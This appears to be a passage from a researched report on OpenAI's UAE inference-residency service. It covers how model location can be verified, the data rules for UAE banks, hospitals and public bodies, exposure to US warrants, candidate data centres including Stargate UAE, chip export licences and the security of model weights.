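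The engineers could also send the same short, invented prompt to the UAE and European addresses several hundred times each, using GPT-5.2 for both, and compare the fastest replies. If the UAE address were consistently about 100 milliseconds faster, that would fit with local GPUs, but also with UAE requests going to faster or less busy machines elsewhere. OpenAI could also move the work the next day.

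### Research on proving where a model runs

Several research groups have worked on stronger checks, but most of these need access that an API customer doesn't have.

Some methods combine delays measured from many places. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) did this in a way that tolerates some dishonest participants, and located internet addresses to within 100 kilometres across much of the area it tested. The bank could test only the address of OpenAI's public server, which may be far from the GPU. Looking the address up in a location database is a weaker test still. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Lopez, Prasad and Addepalli, 2026) points out that such lookups are easy to fool with a proxy or VPN.

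Measuring delay can reveal more about a GPU if the chip itself takes part in the test. A trusted server nearby sends the chip an unpredictable question, and the chip uses a key that only it holds to answer. A fast, correct answer limits how far the chip can be from the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, found delay-based methods the most promising. It mainly aimed to help governments catch smuggled chips, so the method would locate a chip without showing whose prompts it processes.

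Another approach uses attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a statement about the software running on it. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues (2025) note that existing attestation for protected virtual machines certifies what code is running but not where, and they propose a way to tie the machine to a particular data centre as well. Lopez and colleagues also propose using evidence signed by the hardware to link software to a location. Their proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit for discussion as a possible internet standard, and cloud companies have no obligation to adopt it.

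Customers who rent a whole GPU usually learn only its model name and region, but *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program they can run on the chip to learn more. The program measures how long the chip's processing units take to reach different parts of its memory, and combines the pattern with network evidence in a certificate that others can check. The bank could not use this program because OpenAI's API customers can send prompts to a model but can't run their own programs on its GPUs.

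*TOPLOC* instead describes a way to check whether a provider has used the model and prompt it claims. The provider produces a fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, which a checker compares with its own calculations. In the researchers' tests, the method detected every unauthorised change without a false alarm. It also worked across different types of GPU, which is useful for checking the model but means that the fingerprint doesn't reveal which machine produced it. The checker also needs the model's weights, which OpenAI doesn't give customers for GPT-5.2.

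The companies that run the GPUs are in a better position to collect evidence. According to the trade site Parameter, Nvidia has developed a tool that estimates a GPU's location from network delays and cryptographically protected data from the chip. OpenAI or its data centre operator could use such a tool and give the results to an independent auditor. The auditor would still need access to OpenAI's routing records to establish that the tested GPUs were the ones that handled the bank's requests.

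## What the law asks of UAE banks, hospitals and public bodies

Whether a customer needs GPUs in the UAE depends on which rules it must follow. The country has no single law on where organisations must keep their data. A bank, a hospital and a ministry answer to different authorities, and Dubai and Abu Dhabi add their own rules to the federal ones. Some rules restrict where an organisation can store data, while others restrict where it can process data or whether it can send it abroad. OpenAI's commitment covers storage and GPU work but not CPU work, so its service fits some of these rules better than others.

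| Rule | Storing data abroad | Processing data abroad | Sending data abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Bank outsourcing regulation (2021) | The bank's master record must stay in the UAE | No separate rule | Needs Central Bank approval and the customer's written consent |
| Health data law (2019) | Prohibited, with exceptions | Prohibited, with exceptions | Prohibited, with exceptions |
| Personal data law (2021) | Allowed on conditions | Allowed on conditions | Allowed on conditions |
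| National Cloud Security Policy | The organisation must know where | The organisation must know where | The organisation must check the provider's legal jurisdiction |

### A bank that sends complaints to a model

The Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) would probably treat the Abu Dhabi bank's complaints software as outsourcing. *Other Regulations* (2021), the part of the CBUAE rulebook that contains the Outsourcing Regulation for Banks, defines outsourcing to include any agreement under which another party continuously performs an activity that the bank does or could do itself. Sorting complaints and drafting replies both fit that definition.

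CBUAE's *Article 6* (2021) requires a bank to keep its "Master System of Record" in the UAE at all times. This record consists of all the data the bank needs for its core activities, including confidential customer data. The bank can meet this requirement with its own systems, regardless of what it sends to OpenAI. For example, if it logs a complaint in a database in Abu Dhabi, the record stays there when the software sends a copy to a model. With Central Bank approval, branches of foreign banks can keep only a copy of the record in the UAE, but they must update that copy at least daily.

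Article 6 is stricter about sharing data. A bank may share a customer's confidential data outside the UAE only if the Central Bank approves and the customer has consented in writing beforehand. The customer must also acknowledge in writing that someone may gain access to the data through legal proceedings abroad. In *New Outsourcing Regulation for Banks Operating within the UAE*, Simmons & Simmons asked how the Central Bank would manage these approvals and what form of consent would be enough, neither of which Article 6 specifies.

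If OpenAI ran the model in Frankfurt, the bank would be sharing each complaint outside the UAE. Inference residency removes that problem for the GPU work. But Article 6 has no exception for data that is abroad only briefly or that no person looks at. If OpenAI decrypted a request in another country before passing it to a GPU in the UAE, a cautious lawyer would treat that as sharing too. The bank could argue that a router only passes the data on, and that nobody abroad receives it for their own use. That argument is weaker for text extraction, because a program abroad has to open the whole document.

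The complaints software can avoid extraction by sending plain text, but decryption is harder to avoid. Unless OpenAI agrees in the contract to decrypt requests inside the UAE, the bank may need the Central Bank's approval and written consent from every customer whose complaint it sends. At 100,000 complaints a month, this would require a lot of paperwork.

The bank could also remove customers' identities before sending data to OpenAI. Under CBUAE's definition, data is confidential if it relates to a customer whom the recipient can identify, from the data alone or together with other information the recipient has or is likely to get. If the bank replaces names and account numbers with codes and keeps the key to itself, OpenAI probably can't identify most customers. Complaints are harder to anonymise than account tables, because a customer who mentions running the only pharmacy in a village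 may be identifiable without a name.

Some of a UAE bank's obligations don't depend on where the GPUs are. The bank may not share confidential data with a provider domiciled in a country that can't protect the data as well as the UAE does. If its contract is with an American OpenAI company, the bank has to assess American law even if all the computing happens in Abu Dhabi.

The contract must also let the Central Bank obtain the bank's data on request and visit the provider's premises. The provider must report data breaches without undue delay, and may not give anyone else access to confidential data unless the bank or the customer authorises it. Subcontractors that handle the data, which could include the company that operates the GPUs, must meet the same requirements. A bank should check whether OpenAI's standard contract contains these terms and negotiate any that are missing.

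The outsourcing regulation applies only to banks, so the insurer with the ChatGPT workspace must check the rules for its own industry. The Central Bank's consumer protection rules apply more widely. According to Chambers' *Customer data protection in the UAE banking sector*, licensed financial institutions must keep personal data and records for at least five years and report material breaches to the Central Bank without delay. With Zero Data Retention, OpenAI would keep neither the complaint nor the drafted reply, so the bank would have to save any copies it needs for its records.

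A post on Microsoft's support forum shows how broadly some customers interpret the outsourcing regulation. In *Request for Confirmation on Data Residency for Azure OpenAI PTUs*, posted in November 2025, Ramakrishnan cited the regulation and asked Microsoft to confirm that all processing of prompts and answers stayed in its UAE data centres. The customer also asked whether sampled prompts, outputs or even metadata could leave the country for abuse monitoring, and said the answer was critical to going ahead. An OpenAI customer with the same concerns would need a commitment that covers abuse monitoring as well as the location of the GPUs.

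The Central Bank has since become more involved in AI and cloud computing. On 23 February 2026, it announced a guidance note on the responsible use of AI by financial institutions. Hadef & Partners (2026), a UAE law firm, noted that the guidance isn't legally binding but indicates what supervisors will expect.

The Central Bank has launched a "sovereign financial cloud" with Core42, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. In Pinsent Masons' *Sovereign financial cloud launch prompts UAE firms to rethink cloud and data strategies*, the lawyer Marie Chowdhry said the Central Bank had long expected sensitive financial data to stay in the UAE or "under effective local control". Chowdhry thinks firms will have less room for special contractual arrangements. If so, a bank that relies on individually negotiated promises from OpenAI may find it harder to convince its supervisor.

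### A hospital that drafts discharge summaries

The health data law is the clearest legal reason for a UAE customer to want local GPUs. Article 13 of *Federal Law No. (2) of 2019* prohibits storing, processing, generating or transferring health data abroad if it relates to health services provided in the UAE. (The official English translation has "transform" instead of "transfer".) The prohibition would cover a Dubai hospital using ChatGPT on servers abroad to turn doctors' notes into discharge summaries. The only exceptions are those made by a health authority's decision, in coordination with the health ministry.

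When a model writes a discharge summary, it processes the doctors' notes and generates new health information. If the hospital had UAE storage without inference residency, OpenAI could do this work on GPUs abroad, and the hospital would then break the law unless one of the exceptions applied. With inference residency, the work takes place in the UAE.

Article 13 applies to CPUs as well as GPUs. The law defines processing as creating, entering, amending, updating or deleting information electronically. If a hospital uploads a scanned referral letter and OpenAI extracts the text in another country, that creates electronic health information abroad. The hospital could extract the text with its own software in Dubai and send ChatGPT only the text. It would still need to ask OpenAI whether servers abroad handle the text during routing, because Article 13 also covers transfers.

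A breach of Article 13 carries a fine of AED500,000 to AED700,000 (about $136,000 to $191,000). Health authorities can also impose disciplinary measures, including separate fines of up to AED1 million and the loss of access to the national system for exchanging health records. The law also applies in free zones and covers health insurers as well as hospitals. It could therefore apply to the insurer if an employee uploaded a medical claim instead of a commercial contract.

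Fawcett's *Setting Healthy Boundaries* reports that regulators issued no formal decisions allowing transfers for nearly two years after the law appeared. In 2021 the health ministry adopted ten exceptions. Several concern cross-border care, such as treatment abroad, samples sent to foreign laboratories and telemedicine. Others cover insurance claims, scientific research, drug safety and transfers that patients request. None specifically covers cloud computing or AI.

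The exception most likely to help covers other health data that a "health entity" agrees to transfer or store abroad, subject to public security, public interest and public health. A copy of the data must stay in the UAE, and the consent must be documented. It isn't clear from Fawcett's summary whether a hospital counts as a health entity that can approve its own transfers, or whether only a regulator can approve them. A hospital would be safer checking with its regulator before approving its own transfers.

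An insurer can use the insurance exception only if it operates in the UAE, stores all the data there, obtains the patient's written consent and removes identifying details before a transfer. It could not use the exception to send complete claim files abroad for text extraction.

Hospitals in Abu Dhabi face stricter rules. Baker McKenzie (2022) reported that the emirate's Department of Health prohibited its licensees from exporting health data and required them to identify and disconnect cloud services that processed it. Licensees also needed the department's authorisation to share health data with third parties, even after removing patients' identities. Goud, a lawyer at Al Tamimi & Company, wrote in June 2022 that approval was required before storing patient data in any cloud service. These accounts are four years old, so hospitals should check the current standards. If these rules still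 apply, an Abu Dhabi hospital needs its regulator's permission to use ChatGPT with patient data, even if OpenAI does all the processing in the emirate.

### A public body that uses a cloud service

The federal personal data law excludes government data and government bodies that process personal data. Ministries must instead follow information security rules, including the National Cloud Security Policy from the UAE's Cyber Security Council. According to Pinsent Masons' *Security policy supports shift to cloud in the UAE*, the policy is mandatory for cloud providers and for government and critical infrastructure organisations when they buy cloud services, while other customers can treat it as good practice.

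The UAE Cyber Security Council's *National Cloud Security Policy* requires these organisations to know the location of their data "at all stages", and its summary refers to where data is "stored, processed, and managed from". OpenAI publicly documents the storage location and the region of the GPUs, but not the countries where CPU work takes place or from which staff manage the service. The summary doesn't require all of these places to be in the UAE. A ministry might therefore be able to accept text extraction abroad, but OpenAI would have to disclose where it happens.

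The ministry must also commission independent tests of the provider's security controls, so that it relies less on suppliers' claims. It may need an auditor with access to OpenAI's records to check where the GPUs are. Finally, it must ensure that its provider operates within an acceptable legal jurisdiction. This requirement concerns the laws OpenAI has to follow, which local GPUs don't change.

Dubai and Abu Dhabi have additional rules. According to Goud, Dubai restricted cloud providers from storing its government's data outside the UAE. OpenAI's UAE storage should meet that restriction, provided that temporary storage during CPU work stays in the country or doesn't count. Providers that serve Dubai government and semi-government bodies must also comply with a security standard from the Dubai Electronic Security Center. Microsoft's *UAE DESC CSP Security Standard* describes how an accredited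 auditor inspected the company's data centres in Dubai and Abu Dhabi before Microsoft received its certificate. A Dubai agency should ask OpenAI for a certificate that covers the service it plans to use.

As of 2022, Abu Dhabi government bodies had to host information classified as "Restricted" on the emirate's own infrastructure. They could use a public cloud only if they made a business case and what was then the Abu Dhabi Digital Authority approved it. Under such a rule, having OpenAI's servers in the emirate isn't enough, because the government doesn't own them.

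The authorities responsible for some of these rules are changing. On 14 June 2026 the UAE announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which will set standards for managing data and AI and promote compliance across federal bodies. It takes over the government's AI office, the telecoms regulator's digital government functions, and a data office that never became fully operational (Morgan Lewis, *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data*, 2026).

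### Other companies and the financial zones

A retailer or law firm on the UAE mainland (outside the free zones) has more freedom than a hospital. The UAE's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) covers much of the personal data that such companies handle, but it doesn't apply to health or banking data that has its own legislation. It defines cross-border processing to include transmitting, receiving, sharing and using data outside the country, which would cover text extraction abroad and probably routing.

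The law allows a company to send personal data to a country that the data authority has approved as having adequate protection, or under a contract that binds the recipient to the law's requirements. The company can also rely on the explicit consent of the person concerned, or show that the transfer is necessary for a contract with that person. A retailer can therefore use ChatGPT lawfully without GPUs in the UAE, although local GPUs reduce how much data it has to justify sending abroad. It must also keep a record of cross-border processing, so it still needs to ask OpenAI where any other processing takes place.

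The law has been in force since January 2022, but as of June 2026 the government had still not issued the regulations that companies need to apply it in detail, Morgan Lewis reported. Nor had it clearly assigned anyone to enforce the law against private companies. EdLaw's *UAE — Personal Data Protection Law* (2026) says companies have six months from the publication of the regulations to comply, so that period has not begun. EdLaw nevertheless considers the main duties already in force. Lawyers expect the new federal authority to complete the regulations, which could change the conditions for sending data abroad.

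The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) are financial zones, each with its own commercial laws, data protection law, courts and regulator. For companies there, the rest of the UAE is another jurisdiction, as The Law Reporters discuss in their guide to cloud compliance. A fund manager in the DIFC might therefore need a legal basis for sending personal data to a GPU elsewhere in the UAE. The federal health data law still applies inside both zones.

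These rules are also changing. In 2026 the DIFC gave companies 30 days to comment on proposed changes to its AI and data protection rules, Dayanand reported in *DIFC gives firms 30 days to respond to new AI data rules*. In November, a federal decree-law allowed firms in the financial zones to serve mainland customers, Jain reported in *UAE eases rules for financial free zones to do business on mainland* (2026). More firms may have to work out which data rules apply to those customers.

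### The "closed regional loop"

El Hamzawi's remark about a "closed regional loop" was part of a broader claim about compliance. He told Fast Company Middle East that local storage "was not the full answer" for regulated organisations. He said processing data in the country would let banks use generative AI while meeting the region's strict data and privacy requirements.

Storing data in the UAE is not enough to comply with the Central Bank's rules or the health data law. Both also cover more than GPU work, the only processing OpenAI has committed to doing in the country. A bank can comply only if OpenAI also decrypts and routes its requests in the UAE, and a hospital only if no server abroad handles patients' records at any stage.

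According to the magazine, how fully the new arrangement satisfies regulators in every sector "is still being worked out". It quoted no regulator, but reported that the change had helped banks, health organisations and public bodies move beyond pilot projects. Their compliance teams may have been satisfied with OpenAI's commitments, or the organisations may have limited what employees could upload. Their progress is evidence of demand, but other banks can't tell from it whether the Central Bank would approve their plans.

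El Hamzawi also told the magazine that the service keeps a bank's processing within UAE jurisdiction. A GPU in Abu Dhabi is subject to UAE law, but OpenAI is still subject to US law.

### A US warrant for data in the UAE

Suppose US prosecutors suspect one of the bank's customers of evading sanctions. They believe bank employees discussed the customer's payments in a ChatGPT workspace, and OpenAI stores those conversations in the UAE.

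The prosecutors could use the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018 after a long dispute in which Microsoft argued that a US warrant could not reach emails it stored in Ireland. The act requires communications and cloud providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if it is stored abroad. OpenAI very probably counts as such a provider, since it stores and processes customers' data over the internet.

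To obtain the content of the conversations under the Act, prosecutors would normally have to persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime in them. They would then serve the warrant on OpenAI in the United States, which would have to retrieve the conversations from its UAE storage. The prosecutors would not need a UAE court or the data centre's operator to cooperate.

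OpenAI could challenge the warrant, but it could use the Act's procedure for resolving conflicts with foreign law only if the foreign country had a special agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but the UAE does not appear to have one. OpenAI could still ask the judge to consider UAE law under older legal principles, though the judge would not have to give it priority.

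OpenAI states in its policy on law enforcement requests that it discloses users' data only in response to valid legal process and requires a search warrant or its equivalent for content. This could protect the bank from informal or overly broad requests, but not from a valid warrant, since a company's own policy can't exempt it from a court order.

OpenAI can hand over only the data it still has. It may be able to produce ChatGPT conversations for as long as the workspace keeps them. If the bank uses the API with Zero Data Retention, OpenAI may have almost nothing to produce except uploaded files and short-lived caches. The location of the GPU makes little difference, because most of the data in its working memory disappears soon after the model answers. To limit what OpenAI could hand over under a later warrant, the bank should therefore pay more attention to retention than to inference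 residency.

A court can also order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, a US judge hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu or API customers with Zero Data Retention, and the continuing obligation ended that September. The terms of the order exempted these business customers regardless of where their data was stored.

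If a financial institution stores data in a UAE cloud region run by an American provider, both UAE and US law can apply. Intelligent CIO Middle East says that UAE law governs data a financial institution stores in a UAE cloud region "rather than the laws of the cloud provider's home country". On the following page, however, it mentions foreign legal access requests as a reason that organisations look for sovereign cloud services.

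The Central Bank's rules have a similar gap. Under Article 6, a bank that shares a customer's data outside the UAE must get the customer to acknowledge that the data could be accessed under foreign law. That requirement doesn't apply if the data stays on OpenAI's servers in the country, although a US warrant could still reach the data. A bank that wants to be open with its customers could tell them about this possibility anyway.

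### What UAE authorities can obtain

UAE authorities can get data in several ways, including through a provider's customers. The Central Bank can require a bank to supply data and can inspect the bank's outsourcing provider, because the outsourcing contract must allow both. It can demand data that a foreign company holds abroad, but it can inspect a provider more easily in Abu Dhabi than in Texas.

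The health data law lets providers disclose patient information without the patient's written approval when a court or other competent judicial authority requests it. Health authorities can also request information for inspections and to protect public health. Hospitals must join a central system that the health ministry uses to collect and exchange records. World Health Expo's *UAE law protecting personal health data and information* interprets these provisions as giving the ministry and other government bodies the right to examine any health information stored in the country.

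The state can also use its ordinary powers over people and equipment on its territory. A court could order a local data centre operator to preserve a server, or investigators could seize it. Encryption might prevent them from reading the disks, and they would struggle to recover a particular prompt from a GPU's memory after the model had answered. Even so, OpenAI puts more equipment within reach of UAE authorities when it moves processing into the country.

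Some customers, such as ministries, may choose UAE residency because they want UAE courts to have the final say over their records. A foreign company with a Dubai office may be more worried about the UAE government than the American one, and UAE residency could increase the legal exposure it most wants to avoid.

US and UAE demands can also conflict. If US prosecutors obtained a warrant for the Dubai hospital's conversations, OpenAI would have to move health data abroad to comply. None of the ten exceptions generally permits transfers under foreign warrants, so OpenAI or the hospital might have to choose between complying with the warrant and avoiding a fine under Article 13. The prosecutors could ask UAE authorities to obtain the records through official legal cooperation, but the CLOUD Act doesn't require them to try this first.

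### Location and control

The best argument for local processing is that the law treats data differently depending on where it is processed. For a hospital, moving inference into the UAE can make a prohibited use permissible. For a bank, it reduces the amount of confidential data that needs special approval. Without inference residency, OpenAI could also do the GPU work on an Emirati bank's prompts in a country that is home to neither the bank nor OpenAI, where the government might have its own powers to intercept or seize them. UAE regulators can also inspect local equipment and order local staff to cooperate, which they cannot do abroad.

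A sceptic would reply that a US warrant can reach the data wherever the machines are, because OpenAI still operates the service, chooses which models run there and can retrieve what it stores. Leasing the GPUs from an Emirati company would not change this as long as OpenAI could still retrieve the data. Customers that hold their own encryption keys could revoke access to make stored conversations harder to retrieve, but ChatGPT could not then use them.

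GPUs in the UAE help hospitals and banks comply with local rules on where data goes, but they don't protect data from US warrants. If a ministry preparing for a dispute with the US government used OpenAI's service, US courts could order the company to hand over the ministry's files even if every model calculation were carried out in Abu Dhabi. A service operated by OpenAI is therefore unsuitable for files the ministry can't risk disclosing to Washington.

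## Which data centres could supply the GPUs

OpenAI has not disclosed where in the UAE it runs its models, and in its help article it names no site, owner or operator for the GPUs. This is a problem for a bank, because its outsourcing contract must let the Central Bank visit the provider's premises. OpenAI would have to tell the bank privately which building it uses.

Fast Company Middle East described the models as running on "dedicated GPUs" in the UAE, and Middle East AI News used a similar phrase in August 2026, but neither outlet named a data centre. "Dedicated" could mean that OpenAI owns the machines or that it has reserved them in another company's building.

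### Microsoft's data centres

The best public clue is where customers' data is stored. In November 2025, Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers* reported that this data would be stored in the UAE data centres of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and that OpenAI might also use its own local infrastructure as demand grew. OpenAI had not yet offered local inference in the UAE, so the report doesn't show where the GPUs are.

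Microsoft could already run OpenAI's models in the country. It sells access to them through Azure OpenAI, a service separate from OpenAI's own. When Ramakrishnan, the customer who cited the Central Bank's rules, asked about this service in November 2025, someone replied anonymously on Microsoft's forum that reserved capacity in the UAE North region was designed to run the model there. That reply did not commit Microsoft to anything, but Microsoft itself said that month that it was using GPUs in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI and other developers.

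Azure is therefore the most plausible site, but this is an inference from what Microsoft could do, and OpenAI may have made other arrangements. Oracle, one of OpenAI's main suppliers of computing power, also has cloud data centres in Dubai and Abu Dhabi.

OpenAI publishes a list of sub-processors, the outside companies that handle customers' data on its behalf. The version that took effect on 30 April 2025 listed Microsoft as a provider of cloud infrastructure in 16 countries, including the UAE (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI did not offer UAE customers even local storage until months later, and the same entry included South Africa, where OpenAI offers neither local storage nor local inference. A listing therefore means only that Microsoft may process some customer data in that country.

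The list may be more useful for ruling a company out. According to *AWS processes customer data US only*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of companies' terms, OpenAI lists Amazon Web Services only for the United States. If that is still correct, OpenAI's UAE service does not run in the Amazon data centres that Iranian drones damaged in March 2026.

The service could also fit into an ordinary data centre. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, but a one-terabyte model would fit on four of Nvidia's GB300-generation GPUs, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, leaving some memory for the calculations. A thousand of these GPUs could run 250 copies and would need about 2 megawatts, at about 2 kilowatts per GPU including its share of the other equipment.

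### Stargate UAE

The first phase of Stargate UAE, OpenAI's best-known data centre project in the country, is alone a hundred times that size. When tbreak reported the launch of inference residency in August 2026, it noted that Stargate UAE was starting to come online in phases, so a reader could easily conclude that the new service ran there.

Stargate UAE is unlikely to have supplied the GPUs, at least for the service's first months. OpenAI's help article listed UAE inference residency as available by 6 June 2026. On 11 September, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, still described the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE as due to come online later in the year. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry updated on 18 November by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres partly with satellite images,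 lists the site as under construction, with 0 megawatts in operation. The zero is an estimate, because Epoch AI's newest detailed image of the site was a year old.

The GPUs that served customers in June were not at Stargate UAE, unless the partners switched on some machines there early without announcing it. OpenAI could move the work there later without breaking its commitment, which specifies only the country.

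Six companies announced Stargate UAE on 22 May 2025. According to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), G42 would build the data centre, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia would supply GB300 systems, and Cisco would provide networking and security. The Japanese investment company SoftBank was also a partner, but the announcement did not specify its role.

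The announcement didn't specify who would own the chips. Epoch AI considers G42 the likely owner and OpenAI the user. The Straits Times describes G42 as controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI would run its models on chips owned by a company with very close ties to the government.

The planned capacity is 1 gigawatt of the 5-gigawatt campus that the UAE and the United States had announced a week earlier. The partners still plan to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026, but the expected month has changed.

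| Date of statement | Expected opening of the first 200 megawatts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 2026 | The partners |
| November 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Middle East AI News |
| September 2026 | By the end of 2026 | The Straits Times |
| November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | Epoch AI's projection |

Epoch AI based its projection on the first two buildings. Workers began clearing the land in June 2025, and by mid-November the buildings were partly complete. Epoch AI compared them with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was running more than a year late and was due in December 2026. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman site but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expected both sites to be ready at about the same time. The projected date has now passed, but that doesn't show the buildings have opened.

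Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028. Its optimistic case was the third quarter of 2027, which would have required builders to start eight more buildings at once in December 2025. Its November 2025 image showed no clear sign of any of them.

Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. It expects the first 200 megawatts to provide 253,000 H100 equivalents and the full gigawatt to provide about 2 million. The full gigawatt would therefore provide eight times as much computing for five times the power, presumably because the later buildings would have newer, more efficient chips. Epoch AI estimates the full cost at $37.9 billion, compared with $30 billion in the Reuters report.

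UAE residency customers would probably need only a small part of this capacity. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the site could serve a 2,000-mile radius containing up to half the world's population. A company in Mumbai could use the same data centre as a bank in Abu Dhabi, but without any commitment about where its prompts are processed.

### The lease that OpenAI had not signed

In September 2026, several outlets reported that OpenAI had paused plans to lease a huge data centre in the UAE. The story came from The Wall Street Journal, though some coverage credited the Financial Times. *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), from the Russian financial news agency ПРАЙМ, has a Financial Times tag, although its text credits the Journal.

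The Journal wrote that the deal "now appears to be stalled" and that, according to people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had not signed a lease. OpenAI didn't respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Hindustan Times republished the article as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), and BenLurkin (2026) posted its opening paragraphs on the forum Free Republic.

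"Stalled" is weaker than "paused", because negotiations can stall over price, insurance or security without anyone deciding to stop. The Journal's article was mainly about the Iranian strikes, but its passage on the lease didn't give them as the reason for the stall. ПРАЙМ made the link more directly, reporting that OpenAI had suspended its plans after the war damaged similar facilities.

The lease appears to be for Stargate UAE. The Journal described OpenAI as the first tenant of the 5-gigawatt campus, with plans to take 20% of its capacity. That is 1 gigawatt, the same size as Stargate UAE.

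A few days earlier, G42 had told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned, and OpenAI had told the agency it was making "good progress". The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that state-backed companies had continued building during the war. These accounts are compatible with the Journal's, because G42 can build before it has a signed tenant, although this increases its financial risk.

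OpenAI might also use the site without signing its own lease. At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Oracle rents the buildings and supplies computing power to OpenAI. The companies could choose a similar arrangement in Abu Dhabi, where Oracle is due to be one of the operators.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) and Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026) describe them as covering energy, government and investment. The main agreement was about using AI at the state oil company. No report of a signed lease has turned up.

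The delay doesn't seem to have held back inference residency, since OpenAI added newer models to the UAE service in the two and a half months after the Journal's report. If the service runs in an existing data centre, OpenAI can continue it without the lease. It would need more space only if demand outgrew the GPUs it has there.

### US licences for the chips

Since late 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to send Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to the UAE, regardless of who owns them. The requirement applies even though most of the chips are made in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides on each application and can set conditions on security, reporting and who may use the chips. One of its main concerns has been that Chinese companies could obtain the chips through the Gulf or rent time on them over the internet.

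In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips going to most countries, including the UAE. The Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply, and negotiated with individual governments instead. The same week, the two countries launched the new campus under the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

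The UAE accepted several conditions in return for access to chips. The Straits Times reports that it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centres in the United States. ComSoc Techblog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that the UAE would pay for American AI infrastructure "at least as large and powerful" as its own. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft adds that Gulf countries had to exclude equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and follow strict security protocols.

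Exporters still needed individual licences after the agreement. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its licences from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE. Licences granted in September allowed it to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. If OpenAI's UAE service runs on Azure, it probably depends on these licences.

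Later that November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Until then, approvals had mainly let American companies operate their own chips in the country.

It was still too few for the first phase of Stargate UAE. Each GPU in a GB300 system does roughly 2.5 times as many 8-bit calculations as an H100, so the 253,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects would take about 100,000 GPUs:

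253,000 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 101,000

One GB300 unit combines two GPUs with an ordinary processor. Even if the department was counting these units, G42's authorisation covered only 70,000 GPUs. G42 would have needed more licences, or Oracle would have had to import some of the chips under its own licences.

The limits may have loosened since. Epoch AI cites reports that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about what the first phase requires. In September 2026, the Journal wrote that the UAE had persuaded the Trump administration to give it the same access to chips as European countries. That refers to access in general, and G42 and its partners would still have to comply with the conditions of any licences they hold.

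OpenAI relies on its suppliers for some of its work on export controls. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025) reports that Oracle was helping with this work and understood OpenAI's "internal security standards". Peter Hoeschele, OpenAI's head of infrastructure, said in October 2025 that Oracle had become a "one-stop-shop for any country".

### Protecting the model weights

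To run GPT-5.6 in the UAE, OpenAI has to put a copy of the model's weights on machines there. For an American company that keeps the weights of its best models secret, this may be a bigger step than storing customers' files abroad.

Someone who stole the weights could run the model without paying OpenAI, train it further and remove its safeguards against misuse. OpenAI couldn't switch off a stolen copy the way it can close a misused account. The theft wouldn't in itself expose customers' conversations, because inference doesn't change the weights, but an attacker with that much access might also be able to read prompts.

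A thief could steal model weights by breaking in over the network, bribing an employee or tampering with the equipment. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the think tank RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a system that holds the weights. It concludes that a developer would need far better security to stop a determined government than to stop ordinary criminals.

Concern about the UAE is partly about China. G42 used to have close links with Chinese technology companies, including Huawei. It agreed to remove Huawei's equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, under security assurances that the US and UAE governments backed. Critics in Washington worried that chips or technical knowledge could still reach China through G42's people and business partners.

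The UAE government itself is also a concern. Its national security adviser controls G42, and if G42 owns the building and the chips, its staff may have physical access to machines that hold OpenAI's weights. UAE authorities could also seize a server.

The UAE has strong reasons not to copy OpenAI's weights. It depends on American licences for future chips and on American companies to run much of its AI infrastructure. The US government could refuse further exports if it found that an Emirati company had copied the weights. A stolen model would also lose much of its value within a year or so as newer ones appeared. These incentives would do less to deter an individual employee working for another government.

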